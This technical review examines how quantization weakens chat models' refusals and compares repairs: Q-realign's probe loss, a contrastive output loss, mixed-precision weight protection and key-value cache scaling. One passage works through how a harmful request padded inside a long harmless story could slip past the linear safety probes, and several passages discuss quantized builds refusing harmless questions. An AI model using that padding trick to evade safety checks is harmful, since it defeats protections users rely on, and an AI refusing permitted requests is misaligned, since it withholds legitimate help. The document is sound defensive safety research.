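Q-realign had the lowest harmful score at every level of harmful data. It scored 0.2 points lower than PTST, the best alternative, on clean data and 8.6 points lower when a fifth of the examples were harmful. Its average accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with no defence and almost the same as PTST's. Q-realign also had the lowest harmful scores on the two other chat models in the study.

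The repair takes little compute. For the 7-billion-weight model, Q-realign took 1.4 GPU-hours and 7.0 GB of memory on an A6000, a workstation graphics card. The fine-tuning had taken 14.5 GPU-hours and 28.3 GB. On an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, Q-realign took about 40 minutes. Lisa added 2.2 GPU-hours to the fine-tuning and Panacea added 33.8. PTST added none, so it competes strongly on compute, but its model still needs quantizing, a step already included in Q-realign's time.

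The main text says that all the other methods stayed in floating point, but an appendix says that the undefended model went through PTQ. The undefended average of 37.34% may or may not include some effect of 8-bit rounding, but rounding is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. The harmful score was also higher with fewer harmful calibration inputs, which suggests that the probe loss itself accounts for much of the gap.

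#### Refusals lost to fine-tuning

In the main test, Q-realign restored refusals that fine-tuning had removed, and 8-bit rounding is mild. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same loss would protect refusals from rounding.

A cleaner test would start from the untouched chat model or, better, from a model known to lose refusals at 4 bits. It would quantize that model twice, once using reconstruction error alone and once adding the probe loss, with the same inputs and adjustable parameters both times. Tan and colleagues' experiments at other bit widths don't provide this test because they also start from models that had lost refusals in fine-tuning.

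#### Over-refusal and jailbreaks

The probes' harmful examples come from BeaverTails and the test requests from AdvBench, so the gain extends beyond the dataset used to train the probes. However, both datasets consist largely of openly harmful requests, and the paper does not test jailbreaks or over-refusal.

The probes may miss jailbreaks because they average activations across tokens. Each probe is linear, so a prompt's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Suppose a harmful request of 20 tokens has an average score of 3, and someone hides it in a story of 180 tokens with an average score of −1. The whole prompt then scores (20 × 3 − 180 × 1) / 200 = −0.6, on the harmless side of the boundary. The quantized model might still refuse the prompt, since refusal doesn't depend on the probe. But quantizing with a calibration set of plain requests doesn't directly optimize for preserving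 that refusal, whereas adding jailbreaks labeled "harmful" would.

The choice of probe data also adds to the risk of over-refusal. Harmful requests differ from ordinary instructions in vocabulary and subject as well as intent, so the probes may partly learn to recognise topics such as poisons or weapons, which also come up in harmless questions.

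## Changing the loss on the model's output

Q-realign's probe loss acts on activations inside each layer. A loss on the final output acts on the next-token probabilities, so it accounts for errors that build up across layers, and it applies at the point where a reply opens with "I cannot" or "Sure". Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed such a loss in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* and later renamed the method Contrastive Alignment Quantization. The loss pushes the quantized model away from the model as it was before instruction tuning, and it needs no harmful prompts.

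### Three models and two terms

At every position in the calibration text, the method compares the next-token probabilities of three models:

- p, the pre-trained model, before any instruction tuning
- f, the fine-tuned chat model, which is the full-precision original
- q, the quantized model

It measures the differences by KL divergence. For f and q this is

KL(f‖q) = Σ f(y) · ln(f(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over tokens y.

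The pull term is KL(f‖q), computed over the 500 tokens with the highest probability under f. The push term is KL(p‖q), computed over the 500 tokens where f and p differ most. In both cases the method first rescales the probabilities within the set so that they add up to 1. If the set held only two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, they would become 0.67 and 0.33. The full loss is

L = pull − a · push

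where a sets the strength of the push, and Wee and colleagues use a = 0.75. Minimising L keeps q close to f and moves it away from p.

For harmful requests, instruction tuning has made "I cannot" a much more likely opening and "Sure" a much less likely one, so the first tokens of both belong to the push set. A rounding error that moves the quantized model back towards its pre-trained behavior therefore raises the loss, as intended.

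The restriction to the most likely tokens comes from *OSTQuant* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the PTQ method on which Wee and colleagues build. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of them have negligible probability at any given position. With a small calibration set, those tokens mostly add noise. Hu and colleagues also show why it is better to match the original model's probabilities than to train on the calibration text. Training a quantized Llama-2-7B to predict the next word of WikiText-2 lowered its perplexity to 5.38, slightly better than the unquantized model's 5.47, but it scored 69.9% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A version trained to match the original's probabilities for the top tokens scored 72.7%, even though its perplexity was worse, at 5.94.

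### Rounding inside the loss

The method learns rotations and scalings instead of training the weights directly. These are equivalent transformations, which leave a layer's output unchanged before rounding. Each setting produces a different pattern of rounding errors, and a scaling can even reverse the sign of an error, as in the earlier AWQ example. The method uses the contrastive loss to choose among these patterns.

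The published pseudocode is ambiguous about where the rounding happens. It applies the transformations to the fine-tuned model, computes the loss, updates the transformations, and calls the quantizer only after the loop ends. Taken literally, this means there would be nothing to learn. Without rounding, the transformed model has exactly the same output as the fine-tuned one, so the pull term would always be zero and the push term would be constant.

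The equations in OSTQuant resolve the ambiguity. Hu and colleagues round both the transformed activations and the transformed weights in the forward pass, and their loss compares the quantized model's output with the full-precision output. Wee and colleagues' loop must therefore simulate rounding too. Gradients have to pass through the rounding, usually by means of the straight-through estimator. *RoSTE* (2025) also uses this estimator, in a related method that combines rotations with weight training.

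Once the transformations are fixed, GPTQ does the final rounding of the weights by minimising each layer's reconstruction error, with no push term. The contrastive loss therefore prepares the weights for rounding but doesn't control the final rounding. If the loop simulated round-to-nearest, GPTQ would leave different errors in the same transformed weights, and the earlier evidence suggests that the exact pattern of errors can determine whether refusal rises or falls.

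The method takes slightly longer to run than OSTQuant. For Llama-2-7B, the optimization took about 26 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with about 22 minutes for OSTQuant. The learned transformations merge into the weights, so they don't slow down the finished model. The developer needs the pre-trained base model as well as the chat model, so the method can't be used on chat models released without their base version.

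### What the push term adds

The analysis in this section and the next two is this report's own, except for the results credited to Wee and colleagues. It lets q take any value, but a real quantizer can produce only the outputs that result from some pattern of rounding.

The push term distinguishes an error that strengthens refusal from one that weakens it, which ordinary KL divergence hardly does. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance. The fine-tuned model refuses with probability 0.9 and the pre-trained model with probability 0.5. One rounding error widens the gap between the two logits by 0.25, and another narrows it by 0.25.

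| Refusal probability in the build | KL from the fine-tuned model | Contrastive loss, a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.0030 | −0.31 |
| 0.900 (exact copy) | 0 | −0.38 |
| 0.920 | 0.0026 | −0.46 |

The contrastive loss is clearly lower for the error that strengthens refusal, whereas KL alone is almost the same for both errors. This is an advantage over the usual objectives, and it requires no examples of refusals because the difference between f and p supplies the direction.

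The same table also shows that the contrastive loss is lower at 0.920 than at 0.900. This is a problem because it means an exact copy of the original is not the best result.

### Copying or exaggerating

In an appendix, Wee and colleagues claim that the full-vocabulary version of the loss, with a = 1, reaches its minimum exactly when the quantized model equals the fine-tuned one. The two-option example contradicts this:

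| Quantized model (refuse, comply) | Loss at a = 1 |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), equal to the fine-tuned model | −0.51 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | −1.47 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | −2.39 |

Each further tenfold cut in the probability of complying lowers the loss by about 0.92, so the loss has no lower bound. The proof in the appendix makes a small error. Because the pull term is never negative, the loss can't fall below −KL(p‖q), but the appendix uses −KL(p‖f) instead, which would be a fixed bound. The correct bound depends on q and decreases without limit as the quantized model moves away from the pre-trained one.

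Writing out the logarithms shows what the loss does at other weights. Apart from a constant, the full-vocabulary loss is

−Σ (f(y) − a · p(y)) · ln q(y)

If f(y) − a · p(y) is positive for every token and a is below 1, the minimum lies at

q(y) = (f(y) − a · p(y)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.1, the best quantized model in the example refuses with probability 0.944 and complies with probability 0.056, so it refuses somewhat more often than the original. With a = 0.2, the loss approaches its lowest value as the refusal probability approaches 1. Above 0.2, the bracket for complying is negative and the loss has no lower bound.

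In general, the weight a can't exceed the smallest ratio f(y)/p(y) over the vocabulary. If instruction tuning made even one token a thousand times less likely, the limit would be at most 0.001. Instruction tuning changes the probabilities of many tokens, so the weights Wee and colleagues tested, from 0.1 to 1, are probably all far above this limit.

Some exaggeration could help with harmful requests, because it gives refusals a wider margin against errors that GPTQ adds afterwards. But the loss exaggerates every change that instruction tuning made, including the unwanted ones. For example, suppose the pre-trained model refuses a harmless question that sounds dangerous with probability 0.1, and the fine-tuned model refuses it with probability 0.3. At a = 0.75, the formula gives a refusal probability of (0.3 − 0.075) / 0.25 = 0.9. Under greedy decoding, the fine-tuned model would answer this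 question, but the ideal quantized model would refuse it.

A designer who wants a controlled amount of exaggeration could build it into the target by using the formula above, setting any negative values to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Ordinary KL divergence from that target has a minimum of zero, reached when the quantized model matches the target. This would remove the runaway but not the extra refusals of harmless questions, which result from the choice of p and f.

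### When the loss runs away

Wee and colleagues' ablation on Llama-3.1-8B shows the kind of instability that the analysis predicts. They tried five weights with each of three versions of the loss. The first uses the full vocabulary, the second uses each reference model's most probable tokens, and the third, which is the method's own, takes the push tokens from the largest differences. Each cell gives perplexity, followed by the SafetyBench score in percent.

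| a | Largest differences | Most probable tokens | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.28 / 58.6 | 8.34 / 58.6 | 8.35 / 58.4 |
| 0.20 | 8.31 / 58.7 | 8.45 / 58.5 | 8.42 / 58.5 |
| 0.50 | 8.40 / 58.1 | 8.95 / 58.7 | 8.86 / 59.1 |
| 0.75 | 8.41 / 60.1 | 10.79 / 60.5 | 10.68 / 59.7 |
| 1.00 | 8.43 / 59.0 | 210,176 / 55.2 | 69,031 / 55.7 |

The slope of the loss explains why a = 1 is so much worse than 0.75 in the full-vocabulary version. The slope with respect to the logit of token y is

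(1 − a) · q(y) − f(y) + a · p(y)

The only part of the slope that depends on the quantized model is (1 − a) · q(y), which is zero at a = 1. In the two-option example, gradient descent then raises the refusal logit and lowers the other with a constant slope of 0.4, however extreme the quantized model's probabilities become. At a = 0.5, the slope weakens towards 0.15 but never reaches zero, so the drift continues more slowly. At a = 0.1, the slope reaches zero when the probabilities are (0.944, 0.056), and the drift stops. Q-realign's probe loss also has no minimum at a finite score, but it is much gentler because its slope shrinks as the score rises.

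Wee and colleagues instead attribute the explosion in perplexity to the thousands of unlikely tokens. They argue that the full-vocabulary loss magnifies these tokens' tiny gradients and that the filter removes this noise. The noise can't be the whole cause, because the version limited to the most probable tokens also excludes the unlikely ones, and its perplexity rose even higher.

Selecting by difference keeps the optimization stable in practice, but it does not give the loss a minimum. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and each set holds two. Let f = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and p = (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). The pull set is tokens 1 and 2, and the push set is tokens 1 and 3. Because token 3 is only in the push set, the quantized model can make it arbitrarily rare without raising the pull term, provided tokens 1 and 2 keep their ratio. At a = 0.75, an exact copy of f has a loss of −0.55. Cutting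 token 3's probability from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the loss to −1.44, and further cuts keep lowering it. This can happen at any positive a whenever a token is in the push set but not in the pull set.

Perplexity may have stayed at 8.43 partly because the transformations can only rearrange rounding errors and the optimization is short. But the two unstable versions had the same restrictions, so something about the choice of tokens must matter too. Neither Wee and colleagues' account nor the analysis here explains what it is.

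The build in the bottom row has a perplexity of 69,031 and can't write usable text, yet it scored 55.7% on SafetyBench. That is only 1.5 points below a working build trained on squared error, and higher than the unquantized pre-trained model. SafetyBench is multiple-choice, so its score depends only on how the model ranks a few options, and a model can keep that ranking even when the rest of its output is unusable.

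### The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B

The best-controlled evidence for the push term comes from Wee and colleagues, who compared four losses in the same framework. All four quantized models use 4-bit weights and activations, OSTQuant's learned transformations and a final GPTQ step, and differ only in the loss on the output. MMLU and SafetyBench scores are percentages.

| Model or loss | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
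|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 16-bit | 6.14 | 63.85 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.25 | 62.6 |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.21 | 57.2 |
| KL, full vocabulary | 8.28 | 62.33 | 58.0 |
| KL, top tokens | 8.29 | 62.78 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive | 8.41 | 62.73 | 60.1 |

The contrastive build scored highest on SafetyBench, losing 2.5 points relative to the original, while the KL build lost 4.6. The contrastive build matched the top-token build on general knowledge, so its safety score did not rise at the expense of MMLU, where all four builds lost between 5 and 6 points.

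Most of the recovery comes from the transformations. GPTQ alone scored 36.6% on SafetyBench. Adding learned transformations with the top-token KL loss raised the score to 57.5%, and the push term added the last 2.6 points.

Perplexity was slightly worse than with the other losses. Wee and colleagues attribute this to lower certainty in the model's predictions rather than lost knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the loss drives the quantized model away from the pre-trained one, which predicts Wikipedia text better than the fine-tuned model does (a perplexity of 6.14 against 7.23).

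The 2.1-point gain over KL is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, because SafetyBench has 11,435 of them, which gives a single score a standard error of about half a point. The choice of settings is a bigger concern. Wee and colleagues report scores for five weights and seven sizes of the push set on this same model and benchmark, and the 2.1-point gain comes from the best result in both series. With the push set fixed at 500 tokens, the five weights average 58.9%, which is 0.9 points above KL and 1.4 above top-token KL. All five beat both alternatives, though one does so by only 0.1 points. The push term therefore seems to improve the score, but perhaps by only half the reported gain.

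The results for different push sets are just as uneven. Scores were 57.5% with no push, then 57.0%, 58.4%, 57.4%, 59.1%, 60.1% and 59.7% for sets of 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens. Wee and colleagues describe this as a consistent improvement up to 500 tokens. The larger sets did better than the smaller ones, but scores rose and fell by a point or more between neighbouring settings. Repeating the builds with different samples of calibration text would show how much of this variation comes from the rounding alone.

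#### Where the points came from

Wee and colleagues write that their gains are greatest in the SafetyBench categories most directly targeted by safety training, and they name offensiveness and illegal activities. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this only in part (all figures are percentages):

| Category | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | KL build | Contrastive build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 69.4 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 55.5 |
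| Unfairness and bias | 55.5 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| Physical health | 57.3 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Mental health | 46.9 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 55.4 |
| Illegal activities | 46.7 | 56.4 | 51.0 | 54.1 |
| Ethics and morality | 50.2 | 63.5 | 57.9 | 59.8 |
| Privacy and property | 47.9 | 57.8 | 51.0 | 58.4 |

The contrastive build improved most over the KL build on privacy and property (7.4 points), mental health (6.5 points) and illegal activities (3.1 points). It did 1.8 points worse on offensiveness.

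Pushing away from the pre-trained model assumes that the fine-tuned model gives better answers. That assumption fails for offensiveness, where the pre-trained model scored 12.6 points higher than the fine-tuned one, so the loss pushes the model away from the better answers. The contrastive build scored below both the KL build and the original in this category. Its drop of 1.3 points from the original is too small to prove that the push caused it, but it is in the direction that the loss would produce.

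### Refusal on one model

Wee and colleagues measure harmful compliance itself on only one model, Qwen2-7B. The contrastive build had the lowest attack success rate on AdvBench and the highest SafetyBench score.

This is the most relevant result in the paper because it concerns how the model responds to harmful requests. That a loss with no harmful prompts in it could lower harmful compliance is also encouraging. But the paper shows the result only in a plot, without error bars or a table of rates, and only for one quantized copy of one model. Wee and colleagues call it a measure of robustness to jailbreaks, although AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests.

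On SafetyBench, the contrastive build of this model scored only 0.3 points higher than the top-token KL build. If the contrastive build's refusals are much firmer, the benchmark used for every other model barely reflects the improvement. A model whose refusals nobody has tested could also gain on SafetyBench without any change in how it refuses.

Wee and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal. This is a serious gap because this loss inherently tends to amplify refusals. Rounding alone can also shift over-refusal in either direction, as it did in the small models that Abbas and colleagues tested. A lower attack success rate on Qwen2-7B therefore may or may not come with more refusals of harmless questions.

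### Wikipedia text and the meaning of "unsafe"

The method calibrates on 128 passages of WikiText-2, which Wee and colleagues present as a strength because nobody has to collect harmful prompts. None of those passages contains a request, so the loss never measures refusal directly. The push term preserves the differences between how the chat model and its base version predict the next word of an encyclopedia article, such as differences in formatting, phrasing and confidence.

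This can help refusal only if the weights that produce the differences on Wikipedia text overlap with those that produce refusals. They may overlap, because instruction tuning changes many weights at once, and rounding that erases its effects in one context may erase them in others. The Qwen2-7B result is consistent with such an overlap, but an equally good explanation is that the contrastive loss happened to produce favourable rounding errors in that one build, as ordinary quantizers sometimes do.

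Changing the calibration text would help separate these explanations, and Wee and colleagues list it as future work. The same four losses could be run on chat requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, paired with the fine-tuned model's replies. If ordinary KL on this text protected refusals as well as the contrastive loss does on Wikipedia, the push term and the second model would be unnecessary. KL is also lowest when the quantized model's output exactly matches the fine-tuned model's, so the loss itself would not encourage extra refusals of harmless questions.

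The pre-trained model is also an imprecise stand-in for an unsafe model, since many of its differences from the chat model have nothing to do with safety. And if someone has fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples, f complies with harmful requests too often. The pull term would then train the quantized model to copy that compliance, and the push term could amplify it.

Wee and colleagues suggest generating contrasting pairs from a single aligned model, which would remove the need for the pre-trained one. Another way to make a reference is to ablate the refusal direction in the chat model. This produces a copy that has lost much of its refusal but changed less in other respects, so the largest differences between the two models on harmful requests should mostly concern refusal. They would agree almost everywhere on Wikipedia text, however, so the designer would need harmful prompts.

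### Matching outputs without a push

Contrastive quantization is one of a family of methods that train one model on another's output probabilities. Researchers call this distillation when a smaller model, or one that needs less compute, learns from a larger one. A model that closely matches another's outputs may not refuse the same requests.

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It examines a milder behavior related to refusal, in which a model declines to guess. The 12,148 test questions do not contain enough information for an answer, so the right choice is "unknown". One of the wrong choices repeats a social stereotype. The study counts how often a trained model gives the stereotyped answer where the reference model had chosen "unknown". It then subtracts the changes that occur when the reference model samples its answers again, much as a comparison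 of quantized builds has to allow for churn.

A distilled version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, lost more of these abstentions than a control that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was 1.6 to 2.8 points and appeared with every random seed. But where the reference model seldom abstained, the distilled model's losses were no greater than those from sampling again. A single run on other software showed a gap three times as large, but the repeated runs did not reproduce it.

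Declining to guess about a stranger is a different behaviour from refusing to explain how to make a weapon, and distillation changes a model far more than learned rotations do. The size of the drop under distillation is therefore weak evidence about quantized chat models. But any loss function that averages over all tokens, including plain KL on general text, gives little weight to the few on which a model declines.

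## Keeping selected weights at higher precision

Another method leaves the loss unchanged and stores the weights on which refusal depends at 16 bits, while quantizing the rest to 4. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on OPT-6.7B, keeping a well-chosen 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits undid nearly all the damage that 3-bit rounding did to perplexity, but refusal may not depend on so few weights.

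In the earlier two-weight example, where the gradient was (6, −8), the rounding error (−0.03, 0.04) lowered the refusal margin from 0.3 to −0.2. Rounding the first weight caused 0.18 of that fall, and rounding the second caused 0.32. Keeping the second weight at 16 bits leaves a margin of 0.12, so the refusal survives. Keeping only the first weight at 16 bits leaves a margin of −0.02, so the refusal is still lost.

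Keeping a weight at higher precision can also weaken a refusal. Suppose quantization errors of −0.04 and −0.03 in two weights change the refusal margin by −0.24 and +0.24, leaving it the same overall. Keeping the second weight at 16 bits removes the +0.24, so the margin falls by 0.24, which breaks any refusal with a smaller margin than that. Protecting the weights with the largest gradients reduces the largest possible drop in a margin, but a particular margin may still fall further than it would without protection.

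### Scoring the weights

*Q-resafe* scores each weight by |w × g|, where w is the weight and g is the gradient of a loss with respect to it. The score comes from SNIP, a pruning method. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about −w × g, so the score estimates the size of that change.

The loss is −log p(y|x), the negative log-likelihood of a reply y to a prompt x. *Q-resafe* computes the score for each prompt and averages the results. It isolates the safety-critical weights using Alpaca-cleaned, an instruction dataset that the paper describes as a mixture of harmful and harmless exchanges.

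Two weights on the same grid, with a step of 0.1, show a weakness of this score:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Value × gradient | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Largest change in loss from rounding | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Squared gradient | 0.01 | 1 |

The SNIP score ranks weight A above weight B because deleting A would change the loss more. But rounding moves either weight by at most half a quantization step, and rounding B can change the loss ten times as much as rounding A. A score designed for pruning therefore overrates large weights when it is used for quantization. The squared gradient suits quantization better because it ranks B first.

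The replies in the scoring data matter as much as the prompts. Suppose the model either refuses, with probability P, or complies. If the scoring reply is a refusal, the gradient of the loss is the margin's gradient times 1 − P, ignoring the sign. That factor is 0.01 for a firm refusal (P = 0.99) and 0.4 for a weak one (P = 0.6), so the score depends mostly on weak refusals, which rounding flips most easily. If the scoring reply is compliant, the factor is P, and firm refusals count more than weak ones.

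### What protection costs in memory

If a share p of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest go to 4, the average is

16p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 12p bits per weight

The table applies this to a model with 7 billion weights, leaving out the scales.

| Share at 16 bits | Average bits per weight | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3.5 GB |
| 1% | 4.12 | 3.6 GB |
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.6 GB |
| 40% | 8.8 | 7.7 GB |
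| 60% | 11.2 | 9.8 GB |
| 100% | 16 | 14.0 GB |

Once the share of weights kept at higher precision passes one third, the model is larger than an ordinary 8-bit build, which usually refuses about as often as the original. Protecting scattered weights also means recording where they are, and a one-bit marker for every weight would add one bit to the average size of a weight. Protecting entire channels or layers avoids most of that extra storage and suits the hardware better. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a mixed-precision design that preserves "safety neurons".

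### Critical Weight Protection

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, try to separate the weights that matter for safety from those that matter for everything. Their safety score for a weight is

I_safe − β · I_gen

where each I is the average squared gradient over 128 examples. I_safe uses the likelihood loss on AdvBench, and I_gen uses the same loss on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. A weight with I_safe = 5 and I_gen = 4 scores 1 when β is 1, while a weight with 2 and 0.5 scores 1.5. The second weight ranks higher although the safety loss is less sensitive to it. The subtraction can therefore leave a weight unprotected because general ability needs it too.

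A fairness score works the same way. Its loss is the gap between the model's cross-entropy on a stereotyped completion and on an anti-stereotyped one, and the general loss comes from Wikipedia text. Al Hakim and colleagues add the two scores, keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and quantize the rest with AWQ. By the formula above, the resulting model averages 11.2 bits per weight.

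#### Static and dynamic quantization

Before testing the remedy, Al Hakim and colleagues compared five ordinary quantizers on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two dynamic methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), stayed closest to the original models. Dynamic methods compute the scales for activations from each input, while static methods fix their scales in advance.

Bit width may explain much of this difference. Both dynamic methods use 8 bits, whereas two of the three static ones, GPTQ and AWQ, use 4. The third, SmoothQuant, uses 8-bit weights and activations and was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen.

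Gemma quantized with SmoothQuant produced gibberish, which one harmfulness classifier scored as a 100% attack success rate. The judge for MultiJail, a multilingual set of 315 harmful requests per language, could also label replies invalid. It labeled 99.8% of the same quantized model's English replies invalid and none unsafe.

#### English, Korean and Arabic

The table gives the percentage of MultiJail replies that the judge labelled safe, averaged over three runs.

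| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen, English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

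Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization harms safety most outside English. Part of that effect occurs because the models become less coherent. AWQ cut Llama's safe replies in Korean from 15.2% to 9.6%, but its unsafe replies also fell, from 26.3% to 22.4%, while invalid replies rose from 58.1% to 67.6%. More of Gemma's decline was due to unsafe replies, which AWQ raised from 40.8% to 45.0% in Korean.

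The protected builds improve on plain AWQ in eight of the nine rows, but in those eight they also exceed the original 16-bit model, which is hard to explain. Protection only removes rounding error, so one would expect a protected build to fall between AWQ and the original. Instead, Llama's share of safe replies in Korean rose by 51 points, to more than four times the original's. At least 24 of those points must come from requests that the original answered with nonsense, because only 26.3% of its replies were unsafe. The remaining rounding errors could push a build past the original by chance, but a jump this large suggests some other difference, perhaps in the prompt format or the generation settings.

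The English tests show smaller effects. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should refuse, AWQ raised Gemma's ASR from 5.4% to 8.0%, and protection lowered it to 6.6%. AWQ barely changed Llama's ASR, which was 6.1% at 16 bits and 6.0% under AWQ, but with protection it was 4.3%. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, AWQ changed the outcome on a net two to four requests per model. Qwen's ASR on that set was 12.7% before quantization, 14.0% under AWQ and 10.0% with protection.

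Builds that refuse more than their originals may also refuse harmless requests, and none of these tests measures such over-refusal. On AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of replies to ordinary instructions, the protected builds did better than the originals for all three models.

#### Fairness

AWQ did little damage to fairness in most tests, so protecting selected weights could restore little. On StereoSet, a score of 50 means no preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The original models scored 50.1, 49.8 and 51.1, the AWQ versions 50.5, 50.4 and 48.8, and the protected versions 50.2, 50.0 and 49.6.

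Protecting selected weights recovered the most performance on Jigsaw, which tests whether a model can recognise toxic comments that mention groups such as religions. AWQ lowered Gemma's score from 0.487 to 0.412, and protection raised it to 0.477. All three scores are below 0.5, which is chance, so even the original model could not do the task. On MBBQ, a test of stereotypes in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, protection helped in some cases and hurt in others.

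### *Q-resafe* without fine-tuning

*Q-resafe* is mainly a training method, but its paper also tests a version that only protects weights. This version computes SNIP scores on the 16-bit model, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest. The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent, under three ways of sampling replies. Top-k 200 samples each token from the 200 most likely, and top-p 0.7 samples from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches 0.7.

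| Sampling | Original | AWQ, 4-bit | Protected, "4-bit" | AWQ, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 37.1 | 30.6 | 35.5 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 34.1 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 42.4 | 25.0 | 39.1 |

Protection brought the ASR back to within one percentage point of the original in each case. On Gemma-7B at temperature 0.95, the ASR was 9.4% for the original, 15.2% for AWQ and 9.8% with protection.

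The paper labels the protected build 4-bit but doesn't state what share of its weights stays at 16 bits. The default share in its experiments is 0.6 unless otherwise specified. If that applies here, the build averages 11.2 bits per weight, and Llama-2-7B-Chat would shrink from the 12.6 GB listed in the paper to about 8.8 GB. The paper also lists 3.5 GB for a 4-bit *Q-resafe* model, but that figure is for the trained version. It tests different shares only on the trained version, where the share determines which weights training may change.

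The 8-bit column raises a further doubt. Rounding to 8 bits should do little harm, yet at temperature 0.95 the 8-bit AWQ build exceeds the original by 5.7 points, compared with 7.3 for the 4-bit build. Much of the gap may come from some other difference between the original and the AWQ builds, such as the software. If so, the protected build may have closed the gap for reasons unrelated to which weights were protected.

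### Protecting the key-value cache

Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to the key-value cache and leave the weights at 16 bits. For each token, every attention layer stores a key and a value in this cache, both lists of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's query with the stored keys and uses the similarities as weights to average the values. An error in a key therefore changes how much weight earlier tokens get, while an error in a value changes the content being averaged. In eight of nine models, quantizing only the keys reproduced at least 76% of the loss in refusals.

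Cache quantization is already in commercial use. With an 8-bit floating-point cache in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 30.3% of the requests it had refused at 16 bits. A second 8-bit format with finer steps reduced this to 7.1%.

#### Shared and separate scales

Per-tensor scaling uses one scale for all of a layer's keys or values, while per-channel scaling gives each channel its own. Suppose the values in one channel span a range of 15, while those in a refusal channel run from −0.45 to 0.45. A shared 4-bit scale divides the larger range into 15 steps of size 1, so every value in the refusal channel rounds to zero. With its own scale, the refusal channel has steps of 0.06, which preserve its signal.

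*KIVI* (2024), a widely used cache quantizer, chooses its scales for a similar reason. It reports that outliers in keys stay in a few fixed channels, while values show no such pattern, so it scales keys by channel and values by token. Scaling the keys by token instead made the error in the attention scores almost five times as large. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes the same choice in another quantizer, KVQuant.

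Xu and colleagues turn the difference between the two kinds of scaling into a diagnostic, Per-Channel Reduction (PCR):

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with per-channel scales) / (refusals lost with one shared scale)

PCR is computed at the critical layer, the one where quantizing that layer alone makes the model lose the most refusals. If the model loses 40% of refusals with a shared scale and 10% with separate scales, PCR is 75%. Computing PCR usually takes 20 prompts, but finding the critical layer takes a set of at least 50 more demanding trials for each layer. The whole procedure takes about 35 GPU-minutes.

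#### Three failure modes

Xu and colleagues sort failures into three kinds. In one, "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal depends on channels with small values, and outliers in other channels stretch the shared scale, as in the example above. PCR is high in these cases, and the remedy is finer-grained scaling, usually with one scale for each group of 64 channels.

In "outlier-as-safety", the refusal channels are themselves the outliers, so giving them a separate scale helps little. For example, if a refusal channel's range is 14 and the layer's maximum is 15, the quantization step shrinks only from 1 to 0.93, and the mean squared error falls by 13%. PCR is low in this case, and the remedy is to keep the critical layers at 16 bits. In "multi-layer dilution", small losses in many layers add up, so repairing any one layer does little.

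The evidence for these modes is uneven. The method defines low PCR as below 30%, but the lowest value among the eleven models was 50%, so none is a clear case of outlier-as-safety. Xu and colleagues also give two incompatible explanations of that mode. They first say that the shared scale already represents the outlying channels well, and later that it crushes them.

The dilution explanation also has exceptions. Yi-1.5-9B had the most widespread damage, with 33 of its 48 layers each losing over 10% of refusals, yet finer scales alone restored 73% of the lost refusals. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost more refusals with finer scales in one test. Xu and colleagues attribute this to dilution, although only 3 of the model's 32 layers each lost over 10% of refusals.

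#### How many refusals the remedies restore

The table shows five of the nine main models. The last two columns give the percentage of AdvBench prompts refused by the original model that the quantized model complied with.

| Model, cache bits | PCR | Remedy | Lost before | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 54.5% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 | 100% | Finer scales | 91.8 | 2.7 |
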